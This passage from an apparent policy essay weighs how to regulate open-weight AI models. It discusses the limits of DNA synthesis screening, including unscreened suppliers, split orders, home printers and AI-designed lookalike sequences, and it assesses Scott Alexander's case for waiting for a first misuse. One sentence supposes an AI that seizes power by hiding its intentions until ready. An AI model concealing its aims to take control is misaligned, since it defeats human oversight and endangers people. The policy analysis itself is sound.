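An attacker could still order from a supplier that doesn't screen, divide a sequence among several suppliers, or use a machine that prints DNA at home. AI models that design proteins might also produce a sequence that behaves like a dangerous one but differs enough to pass screening. So a screening law has to cover every supplier and home DNA printers, and somebody has to keep the screening software current. That is still a smaller task than tracking every copy of a model.

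DNA screening is an argument against banning models over biological risks, but it does not address worries about malware, because hacking requires no purchase that a supplier could screen.

### Waiting for a first serious misuse

The blogger Scott Alexander is in no hurry to restrict open models, although he doubts that they can stay unrestricted forever. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly once they begin, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks people who worry about AI have limited political influence and should use it to push for early action only where waiting for the first signs of disaster would be too late.

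Alexander thinks an AI that seized power would fall into this category, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. He puts criminal hacking in the other category. Open models might cause billions of dollars of damage, but the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks are harder to classify. Alexander observes that most people who attempt them fail, and that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. He says AI will make these attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would panic and "ban everything".

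Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because developers can't take back models they have already released. Alexander's argument still partly holds. If the first AI-assisted attack came early, the models already in circulation would only double an attacker's effectiveness, and a ban could still stop more dangerous ones. But the first noticeable attack might come late and itself be a catastrophe.

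Alexander admits that this could happen, since biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. If recognisable attacks happen at an average rate of *r* per year, and the time between a mildly helpful model and a catastrophic one is *T* years, the chance that no warning comes in between is about

e^(−*rT*).

As an invented example, suppose one recognisable attack occurs every two years and the interval lasts one year. The chance of no warning is then about 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI made them four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14%, which is still high for a mass-casualty event.

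An attack is recognisable only if investigators can trace it to an AI model, and they often can't when the attacker has used a private copy. Alexander replies that hacking alone would get the public's attention. That may be true, but a government alarmed by ransomware might pass a law that covers ransomware and not biological threats.

The break-in at Hugging Face is also an awkward example for him. It was the kind of early tremor he has in mind, and it helped start negotiations in the Senate, but Congress had still not passed a law by early December. The models involved were closed and the damage was limited, so a worse incident with an open model might have had more effect.

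Waiting is also risky for people who like open models. Alexander predicts that politicians frightened by an attack would ban everything, and a law written then would probably resemble the modifiability rule. Anyone who prefers a limit based on tested danger has a reason to get it written before an attack.

Because open models lag behind closed ones, a government can wait for a warning that doesn't involve any deaths. A legislature could leave open models alone for now but decide in advance that worst-case testing will become mandatory once a test shows that a closed model can give beginners dangerous help with biology. The test would have to be good enough to detect the danger, and the rule would have to take effect in the few months before open models catch up.
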